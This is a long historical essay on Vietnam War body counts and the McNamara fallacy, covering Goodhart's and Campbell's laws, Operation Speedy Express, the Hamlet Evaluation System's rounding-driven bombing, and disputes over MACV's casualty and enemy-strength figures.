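# Vietnam War body counts and the McNamara fallacy as a case of proxy optimization

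## What was the body count, and what is the McNamara fallacy?

During the Vietnam War, American units reported how many enemy soldiers they had killed in each action, and higher headquarters added up the reports to get the body count. Commanders in Saigon and officials in Washington used it to judge whether the United States was winning. Critics have long argued that units inflated the figures and that the pursuit of high counts changed how soldiers fought.

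In October 1971, while American troops were still in Vietnam, the social researcher Daniel Yankelovich used the term "McNamara fallacy" for making decisions based on what is easy to measure and treating everything else as if it did not matter or did not exist. He named it after Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968. Writers on management, medicine and, more recently, artificial intelligence tend to cite the body count and the fallacy together, often with Goodhart's law and Campbell's law.

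A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they find hard to measure, such as test scores for learning or enemy dead for progress in a war. A proxy can track its goal badly from the start, or track it well enough until somebody attaches rewards to it. It can also be a decent measure that leads the people in charge to stop looking at anything else. Writers cite the Vietnam case as evidence for all of these failures, often without saying which one they mean.

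### Why count the dead?

An army that fights along a front can follow its progress on a map. For this reason, *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its performance in Vietnam, begins with the Normandy landings of 1944. American commanders there could track the number of troops ashore, the territory under Allied control, the phase lines passed (lines on the plan that units had to reach in turn) or the number of Germans killed, wounded and captured. Counting enemy dead was therefore not new in 1965, but in Normandy commanders could check the count against the map. A general who received reports of many German dead in a sector where the line had not moved could ask why. Even in Normandy, the usual measures were sometimes of little use. For three weeks in July, when the front was stuck in the hedgerows, the Allies measured their progress in hedgerows taken.

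The American ground forces that arrived in South Vietnam in 1965 had no such map. They faced both regular units of the North Vietnamese Army and the Viet Cong, southern communist insurgents who drew much of their power from political organization in the villages. The United States aimed to preserve the South Vietnamese government, not to conquer North Vietnam, and that government already nominally held the disputed ground. A battalion could clear a valley, fly out, and find the enemy back a month later. Daddis observes that taking terrain had stopped being a sign of military success.

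Enemy dead were still countable, at least in principle. A letter to President Lyndon Johnson, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, helps explain why counting them was attractive. Its writer told Johnson that progress was easier to identify in "the Big War" (search-and-destroy operations against large enemy units) than in most other areas of American and South Vietnamese activity, and listed battles won near the borders. The fact that progress was easier to see there does not mean that the big war mattered most.

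That further claim came from the strategy of attrition, which means destroying enemy forces faster than the enemy can replace them. In February 1966 Johnson and his senior officials met General William Westmoreland in Honolulu to set goals for the year. Westmoreland led Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US headquarters in Saigon. According to Daddis, the goals that McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave him included wearing down the communist forces as fast as they could send new men into the fight.

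Westmoreland also had other goals. He was to deny the Viet Cong more of its base areas and to advance pacification, the effort to bring the rural population under the South Vietnamese government's protection and control. Pacification had a numerical target too, which was to have 60 percent of the South's population under protection by the end of the year, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *1966 Honolulu Conference*, an official US account. Johnson himself pressed for more work on what some people called the "other war" of pacification and reform. Westmoreland agreed that pacification was vital, but argued that it could not succeed until his forces had destroyed the enemy's troops. If that had to happen first, enemy losses were a more important figure to watch that year than the figures on villages.

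### The crossover point

The Honolulu objective contains a threshold. The crossover point is the point at which enemy losses exceed the enemy's capacity to replace them. Beyond it the enemy force shrinks every month. The arithmetic is a single subtraction:

change in enemy strength = replacements − losses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enemy adds 8,000 men a month and loses 6,000, so its force grows by 2,000 a month, or 24,000 a year. Now suppose that American and allied units report 9,000 enemy dead a month. A staff officer using these reports would calculate that the enemy is shrinking by 1,000 a month and conclude that the crossover has passed. After a year, the officer's estimate of enemy strength would be 36,000 men too low, and it would show a decline when the force had grown.

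The overcount in this example is 50 percent, but anything above a third would have produced the same false conclusion. As the real crossover approaches, which is when a commander would most like to rely on the calculation, a smaller overcount is enough to make it wrong. If true losses were 7,500 a month, an overcount of 7 percent would produce the same error.

The real figures for both replacements and losses were uncertain. In *NIE 14.3 66* (1966), a National Intelligence Estimate, American analysts judged that North Vietnam could train 75,000 to 100,000 individual replacements a year to send south, or roughly 6,300 to 8,300 a month. They thought it might double that number with a maximum effort. They believed communist losses were mounting rapidly, but warned of a "considerable margin for error" in the loss figures.

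In the same estimate, the analysts put the whole communist force in the South at 260,000 to 280,000, of whom only about 38,000 were North Vietnamese troops. Many of the replacements must therefore have been recruited inside South Vietnam, and a figure for men sent from the North does not include them. The leaders in Hanoi could also choose to train more men, which could raise the threshold as American forces approached it.

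### How a count was made

In the simplest case, the soldiers who held the ground after a fight walked over it and counted the corpses. The company reported its count to the battalion, which passed it to brigade and division, and MACV added up the numbers that reached Saigon.

The psychologist Donald Campbell, writing in the 1970s, described the body count as a reform that had gone wrong. By his account, early in the American involvement, the American and South Vietnamese militaries had both issued estimates of enemy casualties that were unverifiable and too large to believe. The body count was supposed to be the sober alternative. It covered only the bodies the enemy had left on the battlefield, so it would miss some of the dead, but someone could in principle check it. The military only later began using it to judge individual battalions as well.

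A strict count of corpses, however, leaves out the dead whom the enemy carried away and the people whom shells and bombs killed in places where no American was going to walk. Operation Attleboro, fought in the autumn of 1966 in Tay Ninh province, northwest of Saigon, shows how large that second group could be. On 6 November artillery and B-52 bombers struck suspected enemy positions. The Americans lost one man killed and 23 wounded, and Daddis gives the enemy's casualties as 170. On 8 November gunners fired more than 14,000 rounds. Over the whole operation American airmen dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance.

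Nobody could inspect the results of all that fire in dense jungle. The number killed in uninspected strikes had to be estimated, usually by people on the side that had fired. Once a clerk had added the estimates to a total, a reader in Saigon could not tell the estimated dead from the bodies somebody had seen.

Washington received the figures in condensed form. For example, the CIA's wartime report *The Situation in South Vietnam* listed 1,622 Viet Cong killed in the latest period, up from 1,122 in the one before. It also gave a kill ratio, the number of enemy dead reported for each American or allied soldier killed. The ratio had risen from 2.2 to 5.9.

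The ratio jumped more because allied deaths fell than because reported enemy deaths rose. Dividing the enemy dead by the ratio gives about 275 allied dead in the new period and about 510 in the old one, so allied deaths nearly halved, while reported enemy deaths rose by 45 percent. Fewer allied deaths are good news, but they are also what one would expect in a week when the enemy chose to fight less, and a reader can't tell from the ratio alone whether that is why they fell.

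### The fallacy and its name

McNamara had built his career on statistical analysis. During the Second World War he belonged to the Army Air Forces' statistical control group, which used data to make decisions such as which equipment suited a given situation. According to a review of Deborah Shapley's biography in The New York Review of Books, the group's leader offered himself and nine colleagues to industry as a package at the end of the war. The Ford Motor Company hired all ten. McNamara rose to be Ford's president, and about five weeks later the Kennedy administration recruited him for the Pentagon.

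According to the review, statistical control placed its officers throughout an organization partly so that managers could count on "an honest flow of data to the top". In Vietnam, however, the body count came from the units whose success it was supposed to show.

Yankelovich ran a marketing and research firm, and had done research for Ford in McNamara's time. On 15 October 1971 he gave a speech called "The New Odds" to a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York. Jono, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, a newsletter essay, quotes his definition. Somebody faces a complex problem "full of intangibles" and measures only the parts that are easy to quantify, either because the other parts are difficult to measure or because he assumes that they can't be very important, or don't exist. Yankelovich then described how a person gets there:

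1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich had no objection to this, as far as it goes.
2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or put an arbitrary number on it. He called this artificial and misleading.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure isn't very important. "This is blindness."
4. Declare that what is hard to measure doesn't exist. "This is suicide."

These steps can lead to a bad decision even when every figure is accurate, because relevant information never reaches the person deciding.

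One story about McNamara fits the pattern so neatly that it warrants a little caution. In *Why Vietnam Matters* (2008), Rufus Phillips writes that early in 1962 McNamara was drawing up a list of things to measure in the war. Edward Lansdale, an Air Force brigadier general, told him the list lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, and McNamara erased it and made a sarcastic remark about measuring it.

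Yankelovich illustrated the fallacy with a case from Ford, though some accounts present the phrase as his explanation of the American defeat in Vietnam. He was speaking to an audience of marketing people, three and a half years before Saigon fell. His research for Ford had included both statistics and findings about what small cars meant to people. Jono reports that as the results went through review, the findings about meaning dropped out and the less significant demographic figures stayed in. Yankelovich took care to call McNamara "a brilliant and dedicated man", but he thought the fallacy threatened many parts of American life, including marketing. He also observed that people in both business and government had celebrated McNamara's method, so he may well have had the war in mind too.

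The trade magazine *Sales Management* printed the text on 15 November 1971 under the title "Interpreting the New Life Styles". Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the four steps from the magazine, which differ slightly from those in the speech. In the magazine's second step, people disregard what "can't be measured", while in the speech they disregard what can't be *easily* measured. The speech's wording is better because the fallacy is about how easily things can be measured.

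Many later writers cite neither. Some, including Stavrow in *The McNamara Fallacy*, credit the passage to a 1972 work, "Corporate Priorities". Independent evidence supports the earlier date. Zornow (1971) addressed the same club on the same October day in *The Meaning of Marketing*. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites a Yankelovich speech to the club, probably the same speech, for his finding that public confidence in business had fallen sharply. Its source is the *Wall Street Journal* of 24 November 1971.

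The idea had a name before Yankelovich gave it one. Reference works cite the historian David Hackett Fischer's *Historians' Fallacies* (1970) for the term "quantitative fallacy", which people now use as a synonym. Kelleher (2021), in *'McNamara's' and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits the idea's later popularity to Charles Handy's book *The Empty Raincoat*.

Kelleher's own definition shows how far the phrase has drifted from Yankelovich's meaning. Kelleher defines the fallacy as measuring something unimportant and passing it off as a valid surrogate for something important, which is a complaint about choosing a poor proxy. Yankelovich was complaining about what people stop looking at, and either problem can easily occur without the other.

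### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks were beginning to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each central bank usually chose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. In his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that research at the Bank in 1970 had found a stable relationship in Britain, and that the Bank came to prefer a broad measure of money, which included interest-bearing deposits. In 1971 the Bank lifted its direct controls on lending. Commercial banks then competed hard for deposits, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money grew much faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The narrow measure, which the Bank had not chosen, continued to follow its earlier pattern. Goodhart noticed that in other countries, too, the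 relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had picked.

Goodhart turned the observation into a joke at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Goodhart (1984) reprinted the paper in *Problems of Monetary Management*. Most people know the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier than the original, and stronger because it drops "tend to".

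In a reference entry reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the law as a throwaway line that rested on "some limited empirical observation". He names two mechanisms. The people under control change their behavior to meet the target. The authorities, who would like to announce a success, may also change their own behavior, or hold back when they notice someone manipulating the result. The second mechanism gets less attention, but a military headquarters has as much reason to hold back as a central bank.

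Campbell reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programs. His law, also from the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. He illustrated both effects with police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved. Some police left complaints unrecorded until they had solved them, which made the rate inaccurate. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, quite possibly including some they had not committed, which damaged the justice process itself.

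Campbell compared the census with the vote count in Chicago, where people trusted the census more even though elections had far more safeguards against cheating. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for a political decision. The body count was his last example.

Neither law requires anyone to ignore other evidence. A general could read every report on village politics, weigh it fairly, and still receive a corrupt body count if his battalion commanders believed that their careers depended on it. The McNamara fallacy can occur even when the count is accurate. If an honest inspector in every company made the count exactly right, a secretary of defense who looked at nothing else would still not know whether the villagers wanted the government in Saigon to survive.

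The count may also have simply been a poor choice of measure. Taken strictly, Goodhart's law assumes a relationship that held before people used it for control. Enemy losses and Allied progress did go together in Normandy, but it is much less clear that losses and progress ever did in Vietnam, where the enemy could replace its dead and return to the same valley. If they did not, even honest reporting would not have made the count a good guide to the war, and there was no good measure for pressure to distort. Campbell's law does not need this assumption, because it applies to any number that people use for decisions, including one that was never a good measure.

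## How was the count inflated, and what did it do to the fighting?

An Army officer's tour in Vietnam lasted a year. He usually spent six months commanding troops in a combat post and six on a staff (Dell and Querubin 2017, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*). Marine officers could stay with combat units for the whole year.

Six months gave a battalion commander little time to make a district safer, let alone prove it. If he won over the villages, or turned them against the government by shelling them, the effects would probably appear only under his successor. But his unit reported enemy dead after each action, and the superior who evaluated him could compare that report with those of neighboring units.

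The obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) includes a story about this kind of pressure. When a colonel discussing the body count said that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, a general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't."

The pressure for a high body count also affected ordinary soldiers. According to Guernica's *Anything That Moves*, a unit with a low count got fewer comforts and fewer helicopter lifts, so its men had to walk. An officer of the 9th Infantry Division said he knew he would be in trouble if he came back with neither a body count nor a prisoner, "so I kept the patrol out". At the *Winter Soldier Investigation*, public hearings held by Vietnam Veterans Against the War in 1971, one veteran testified that his unit had posted a bounty for a body count after a long spell without one.

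### Three ways to raise the number

A unit in this position could pad its reports, report dead civilians as enemy, or change its operations to kill more people. These had very different consequences, though writers often call them all "inflation".

A unit can pad its body count just by writing down a higher number. According to Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, junior officers who took part in the Army's 1970 study of its own professionalism described quotas and orders to go out and recount until they had enough bodies. Double counting also inflates the total, without anyone having to lie, for instance when a rifle company and the helicopter crew supporting it both report the same dead. Padding misleads headquarters, but it doesn't change how the unit fights.

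Reporting dead civilians as enemy inflated the count. It also gave soldiers one less reason to hold their fire when they saw a civilian, because any body would add to the total. Jeffrey Record, an American adviser in the Mekong Delta, watched helicopter gunships fire on a herd of water buffalo and the six or seven children tending it. By his account, which the journalist Nick Turse retells in an investigation for Type Investigations, both the boys and the buffalo went into the official count of Viet Cong dead.

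Changing operations is harder to judge, because a strategy of attrition called for some of those changes. A commander who sent out more night patrols and killed more guerrillas was doing his job. But a tactic can kill more guerrillas and more farmers at the same time, and if the unit reports them all as enemy dead, the farmers' deaths raise the count too.

Checking every report against the corpses would have stopped padding, but not a helicopter crew shooting people in a rice field, because the number of bodies reported would have been correct.

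### Kinnard's survey of the generals

In 1974 Kinnard, by then a professor of political science, surveyed 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, asking what they thought of the war. He knew the reporting system firsthand, having been chief of operations analysis at MACV in 1966 and 1967. He sent the generals 60 questions and promised them anonymity, and about 111 of them, or 64 percent, replied. Jones, a fellow of the US Army War College, describes the survey in an essay on Kinnard's book about it, *The War Managers* (1977).

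Of the generals who replied, 61 percent (about 68) said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent (about 61) called the kill ratio a "misleading device to estimate progress". They had reason to protect the Army's reputation and their own, which makes their answers more credible. However, a third of the generals surveyed did not reply, and their views are unknown.

"Often inflated" also describes how frequently the count was inflated, not by how much. Kinnard later blurred this distinction by telling *The Washington Post* that 61 percent had called the count "grossly exaggerated". Small patrols could pad their reports all the time and the war-wide total could still be roughly right, according to an essay in War on the Rocks.

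The answer also doesn't show which kind of inflation the generals meant. Some of their written comments were about padding. One wrote that many commanders filed false reports "to prevent their own relief", meaning to avoid losing their commands. Another, also quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on "a body-counting mission". That complaint is about the operations themselves.

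A separate question concerned the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops could fire. Dell and Querubin report that only 19 percent of the generals said the whole chain of command had followed the rules carefully before the public learned of the My Lai massacre. American troops had killed about 500 villagers there in 1968. Another 15 percent of the generals said nobody had particularly considered the rules in the daily conduct of the war. The rest chose "fairly well adhered to".

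### Operation Speedy Express

The Mekong Delta, south of Saigon, was flat, wet and densely populated. The 9th Infantry Division fought there in Operation Speedy Express from December 1968 to the end of May 1969, as part of a hurried pacification campaign. Major General Julian Ewell commanded the division for most of the operation. In *Interview I*, Ewell (1985) recalled leading it from late February 1968 until about March 1969.

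According to the *Newsweek* article *Pacification's Deadly Price* (Buckley, 1972), the division had 8,000 infantrymen, 50 artillery pieces and 50 helicopters. Fighter-bombers flew 3,381 strikes in support. The division reported killing 10,899 enemy and capturing 748 weapons. Sources put American deaths at about 240 to 270.

The division's kill ratio comes to about 41 to 1, based on the figure of 267 American deaths in Type Investigations. For March 1969, the division reported a ratio of 76 to 1, when the usual American figure was 10 to 1. It captured only one weapon for every 14 or 15 people it reported killing.

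Weapons were a useful check because they were harder to invent. A sergeant from the division, who wrote anonymously to General Westmoreland in May 1970, explained that a unit had to hand in any weapon it reported capturing. So his unit would report that bullets had destroyed the weapons, or that the weapons had fallen into a canal or rice paddy, even in the dry season, when all the paddies and many of the canals had no water. The sergeant thought Westmoreland must have known.

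Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins* gives the Army's official reasons for the missing weapons: swampy ground, the character of the fighting, and the many engagements that took place at night or involved aircraft. A spokesman for the US command also told Buckley that many guerrillas had no firearm of their own. Buckley called this "patently false", citing overwhelming evidence that virtually all the Viet Cong were well armed.

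The point about night fighting and helicopters deserves more weight. A helicopter crew that shoots people in the dark and flies on will not collect their rifles, but it will not find out who they were either. So the better this explanation is, the less the division can have known about whom it was killing. The swamps explain less, because all ten of the division's infantry battalions worked in the Delta, yet one of them had captured 40 percent of the weapons, according to Major Edwin Deagle, who served in the division and analyzed its statistics. The battalions may not all have worked in the same kind of ground, however.

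From the air, crews and commanders relied on rough signs to tell an enemy from a farmer. One sign was running away, which a crew could make almost anybody do. The sergeant wrote that helicopters would hover over a man in the fields until he got scared and ran, and then shoot him. Another sign was clothing. Major William Taylor recalled flying with Colonel Ira Hunt, Ewell's chief of staff, when the door gunner opened fire on people in a rice paddy. Hunt said they were Viet Cong because they wore black pajamas. Taylor replied that he thought farm workers wore those. Hunt, interviewed in 2006, found it "unbelievable" that soldiers would shoot innocent civilians just to raise a body count.

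Louis Janowski, an adviser in the Delta, estimated in 1970 that if 8 percent of an area's people were Viet Cong, then about 8 percent of the people killed there by another set of helicopter missions were too. If he was right, a larger body count from those missions was evidence of little more than additional shooting.

Kevin Buckley, *Newsweek*'s Saigon bureau chief, and his colleague Alex Shimkin began investigating the operation in late 1971, after Shimkin noticed the gap between bodies counted and weapons captured in MACV's own documents. They went through the records of the civilian hospital in Ben Tre, the capital of Kien Hoa province, where much of the fighting took place. The hospital treated 1,882 civilians for war wounds during the operation, and American firepower had wounded 1,431 of them, or 76 percent. In March, the month of the record body count, American firepower had wounded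 343 of the 368 treated, or 93 percent. These numbers cover only people who reached one hospital, but they don't depend on anyone's judgment of who was a guerrilla.

An American official with long experience in the Delta told Buckley that at least 5,000 of the 10,899 dead were probably noncombatants. If so, the division had overstated enemy deaths by about 85 percent, even if every death it reported was real. *Newsweek* held the story for months and then printed a much shorter version (Type Investigations, 2008).

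The Army's inspector general gave a similar figure in a 1972 report that journalists made public only in 2008. HeraldNet's *Controversial Vietnam general urged body counts* (2009) quotes the inspector general as seeing "no means of determining the precise number" of civilian casualties, but thinking that "a fairly solid case" could be made for between 5,000 and 7,000. "Casualties" usually includes the wounded, while Buckley's official was talking about deaths, so the two estimates may agree less closely than they seem. The communist side's report gave a lower figure, 3,000 people killed, for the first four months.

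The Army had an earlier chance to find out more. Its acting general counsel thought the anonymous sergeant's letter was sincere and asked a respected Vietnam veteran to review it. The veteran wrote that an officer's career could depend on his time in Vietnam. He thought that if units also earned rest, leave and decorations by their counts, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, "would seem to be practically irresistible". Army investigators tentatively identified the sergeant in September 1971, but senior officials closed the case that month, and Type Investigations found no record that anyone had contacted him. The Army seems to have held back in the way Goodhart described.

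Colonel David Hackworth took command of one of the division's battalions in January 1969. In a 2002 memoir he wrote that "a lot of innocent Vietnamese civilians got slaughtered" because Ewell and Hunt wanted the highest count in the country. In a 2001 newspaper column, he pointed out that the division reported more than 20,000 Viet Cong dead in 1968 and 1969 but found fewer than 2,000 weapons. According to Type Investigations, Hackworth was the battalion commander in the sergeant's letters, so he had some reason to place the responsibility higher up. But others in the division, including Taylor and a medic named Gary Nordstrom, also remembered an overriding emphasis on the count.

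Ewell and Hunt (1974) defended their methods in *Sharpening the Combat Edge*, which the Army published. They presented the division's record as a success for battlefield data analysis, which in their view "seemed to help produce sizable increases" in performance and efficiency. They found it difficult to tell whether good concepts or good execution deserved the credit. The book never names Speedy Express. In passages that Type Investigations quotes, Ewell and Hunt deny that they were "obsessed with body count" and maintain that their approach ended up "unbrutalizing" the war.

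Ewell's subordinates said he had never ordered them to kill civilians, according to HeraldNet, and the sergeant knew of no such order either. After he left the division, Ewell issued an order saying he would not tolerate the killing of civilians. This counts against the idea that he wanted civilians dead, but it does little to show that the pressure for a high count was harmless, because that pressure could lead soldiers to kill civilians without an order.

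In April 1969, the month after the record count, the Army promoted Ewell to lead II Field Force, its largest combat command in Vietnam. General Creighton Abrams, who had succeeded Westmoreland, called the division's performance "magnificent". No document shows that Ewell got the post because of the count, but other officers could draw that conclusion.

Speedy Express also looked like a success for pacification. Buckley reports that the share of Kien Hoa province under Viet Cong control fell from 45 to 24 percent, and that officials counted some 120,000 people as newly pacified. But a village elder said his village had 5,000 people before 1969 and none in 1970.

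### Did heavy firepower make villages safer?

Kien Hoa alone can't settle this, because nobody knows what would have happened there with less shelling. Dell and Querubin made that comparison for other hamlets using a rounding rule in a computer program.

The program belonged to the Hamlet Evaluation System, a US rating of how secure each South Vietnamese hamlet was. When it began in 1967, American district advisers simply gave each hamlet a grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). In a revised version that started in July 1969, they answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, and a computer worked out the grade:

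1. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group it started by treating the five grades as equally likely, then updated the probabilities with each answer, using Bayes' rule.
2. It converted the result into an average score, with 5 points for an A and 1 for an E.
3. It rounded the score to a whole number, so that 4.4999 became a 4 and 4.5001 became a 5.
4. It combined the 19 rounded scores into one grade for the hamlet.

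Air planners used a hamlet's final grade, among other things, to decide where to bomb, but they never saw the unrounded score behind it. Because the scores were rounded, two almost identical hamlets could get different grades. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores from surviving data tapes and documents, then compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with those just above it.

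Hamlets that scored just below a grade cutoff were hit more often in the following quarter than those just above it. The share of months with an air or artillery strike near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher, against an average of 28 percent. The gap does not appear for 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody distributed them, which suggests that the grades caused it.

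The economists estimated the effect of the strikes by essentially dividing the difference in outcomes at the threshold by the difference in bombing. The table scales the results to compare a hamlet with no strikes to one with the average level of strikes until the American withdrawal.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect of bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
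| Active Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Active Viet Cong political organization | 25% | +25 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |

The guerrilla squads were made up of local people, so the increase did not come only from outside units moving in. Bombing also lowered a hamlet's next security score, which made further bombing more likely.

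The estimates are imprecise. Given the standard error, the effect on guerrilla squads could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points, and the result for attacks is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The estimates also apply to places that planners bombed because of a borderline grade. A strike on a target that planners had good intelligence about might have worked better.

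Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions. The Marines commanded the northern region and put more effort into living alongside villagers, training local forces and providing services. The Army commanded the region to the south and relied more on search-and-destroy raids and heavy firepower. Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometers of the boundary, armed Viet Cong were 56 percentage points less likely to be present on the Marine side, and Viet Cong attacks were 48 points less likely. These gaps are larger than the sample averages of 32 and 33 percent, so they are better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size. The presence of the Viet Cong's political organization did not differ significantly.

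Both comparisons test the effects of bombing and heavy firepower, not of the body count itself. The Army favored the body count and the kill ratio, while the Marines preferred to track their pacification work. But the two services also differed in tactics and in how long officers stayed with combat units, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the body count. For evidence on the incentive, Dell and Querubin cite a 2016 study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who found that similar rewards in Colombia led to civilian casualties.

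Dell and Querubin also found that, over the course of the war, reported Viet Cong deaths rose near the more heavily bombed hamlets. They warn that these reports were exaggerated and confused civilians with insurgents, so nobody can tell how many guerrillas the bombs killed. An officer who judged the bombing by reported deaths would have thought it was working even where it was bringing more Viet Cong into the villages.

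## Did the body count mislead American leaders?

Units in the field had strong reasons to report high counts. Historians disagree about whether those counts misled the generals in Saigon and McNamara in Washington.

### Was it the main measure of the war?

In the usual account, the body count was the main or even the only measure of progress. Daddis lists five histories, published between 1978 and 2006, that treat it as the primary indicator of success. The narrator of Ken Burns and Lynn Novick's 2017 television series on the war calls it "a single grisly measure of supposed success".

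Daddis reviewed MACV's own reports and found this account too simple. MACV's monthly "Measurement of Progress" report covered force ratios, enemy incidents, air sorties, weapons losses, the security of roads and bases, and how much of the population the government controlled. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, a critical essay on the television series, counts more than 180 metrics.

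Daddis thinks MACV had too many measures and no agreed way to weigh them, so it "attempted measuring everything and ended up measuring nothing". Its officers never settled whether the main threat came from North Vietnamese regiments or from insurgents in the villages, so they couldn't say which figures mattered most. Counting the dead made sense against a regiment in the Central Highlands but was of little use for judging whether insurgents were losing their hold on a village in the Mekong Delta. The staff also put more work into collecting figures than into studying trends. In June 1972, when few American troops remained, a MACV briefing still covered much the same statistics as in earlier years.

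Daddis (2024) writes in *Reconsidering American Strategy in Vietnam* that Westmoreland's strategy was also broader than attrition. American troops would hold off the large enemy units so that South Vietnamese forces could secure the villages.

But a long list of metrics doesn't show how much weight each one carried, since a headquarters can collect 180 figures while its battalion commanders focus on one. Daddis himself notes that kill ratios became a central measure for many combat units, and Askonas believes officers in the field relied on the body count too much even though MACV did not. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, ranks the body count "among the most important" American indicators, which seems about right.

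The other measures could go wrong in the same way. In 1964 American advisers judged South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. A Vietnamese naval officer recalled that the patrols then went where fishing boats were most crowded, rather than where they were most likely to find the Viet Cong.

### Was the total badly wrong?

Askonas doubts that the war-wide count was off by more than 15 or 20 percent. He argues that artillery and bombing accounted for more of the reported deaths than small patrols did, and that assessments of those strikes were more careful. He also appeals to what historians now know about North Vietnamese casualties but gives no figures. His point about bombing is hard to accept because nobody could check whether the estimates from Operation Attleboro were conservative.

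*The War in Numbers* reaches a similar conclusion, though it accepts that officers often invented their figures. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that when he told callers he didn't know his body count, they told him to make one up. But the chapter estimates that fewer than half of communist soldiers' deaths, including those from disease, happened where American or South Vietnamese troops could have counted them. By that estimate, the uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones.

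The postwar totals give this some support. The United States claimed that hostile action had killed 851,000 communist soldiers from 1965 to 1972. Hanoi's figure is 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. However, Hanoi's numbers cover a longer period, may include deaths from other causes, and look like rough estimates because they are rounded to the nearest 100,000. The comparison can therefore rule out an American total three times too high, but probably not one 30 percent too high.

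There is a closer check for 1966, when the official body count was 55,524. The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, which worked under McNamara, examined it in articles that Thayer (1975), in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*, later collected. MACV had tried to test the count against 70 captured documents, including account books, mess registers and medical reports. It did so in two steps:

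1. From the documents, it estimated that 2.13 percent of the men assigned to enemy units died in combat each month.
2. It applied that rate to its own figures for the size of the whole communist force during the year.

The result was about 58,000 deaths, less than 5 percent above the body count, which appeared to confirm the count. But the Systems Analysis office found that MACV had treated every document as if it covered one month. One unit of 596 men had lost 67 over six months, a little under 2 percent a month. MACV's method would have counted this as 11 percent a month.

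Correcting for this cut the average death rate to about 1.5 percent a month. Later intelligence showed that the enemy force had been larger than MACV had thought, which raised the estimate of deaths again. With both corrections, the documents imply about 44,000 deaths, which would make the official count about 25 percent too high. With only the correction for force size, they imply 63,600, which would make the count too low.

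Even the lower estimate assumes that part-time guerrillas and supply troops died at the same rate as combat troops. The documents that recorded losses covered only combat units, which made up less than half of the force. The analysts suspected that irregulars fought less and lost fewer men. They estimated that about 20,400 troops in the combat units had been killed. If everyone else died at half that rate, total deaths would have been about 32,000, and the official count would have been more than 70 percent too high. Askonas's figure of 15 to 20 percent is possible, but the evidence for 1966 is too weak to establish it.

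Errors that cancel out across a country can remain large in a single province. A dead farmer counted as a guerrilla in the Delta might offset an enemy soldier whose body nobody found in the Highlands, but a commander in the Delta would still overestimate enemy deaths in his district.

### How large was the enemy force?

To judge attrition, officials also needed to know the size of the enemy force. Sixty thousand deaths a year would be 20 percent of a force of 300,000 but 15 percent of a force of 400,000. In 1967 the CIA and MACV disagreed over which figure was more accurate.

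*The War in Numbers* describes how MACV arrived at its estimates of enemy strength. In January 1966 MACV listed 79,600 regular combat troops, 16,911 support troops, 103,573 irregulars (guerrillas and village militia) and 39,175 political workers. The figure for regular troops was fairly reliable, though probably too low. The others were based on very little study, and MACV did not change its figure for political workers until October 1967.

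By May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready to roughly double the count of enemy political personnel and raise the numbers for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, and blocked the change. The CIA pushed for higher figures that summer. Even the lowest numbers MACV's analysts could argue for pointed to a total well over 400,000, but MACV had already given the press a total of 297,000. McChristian's successor, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept anything above "the current strength figure carried by the press".

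MACV avoided the problem by changing which enemy forces it counted. In October 1967 it removed the militias and political workers from the total, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852. This change alone reduced reported enemy strength by 20 percent in a month.

MACV had a case for leaving the militias out of its estimate of enemy strength, because many of their members served part-time and had little training or equipment. But a soldier counting bodies could not easily tell a dead militiaman from a dead guerrilla. Militiamen could therefore still be counted among enemy losses after MACV stopped including them in enemy strength, which would make attrition look faster than it was.

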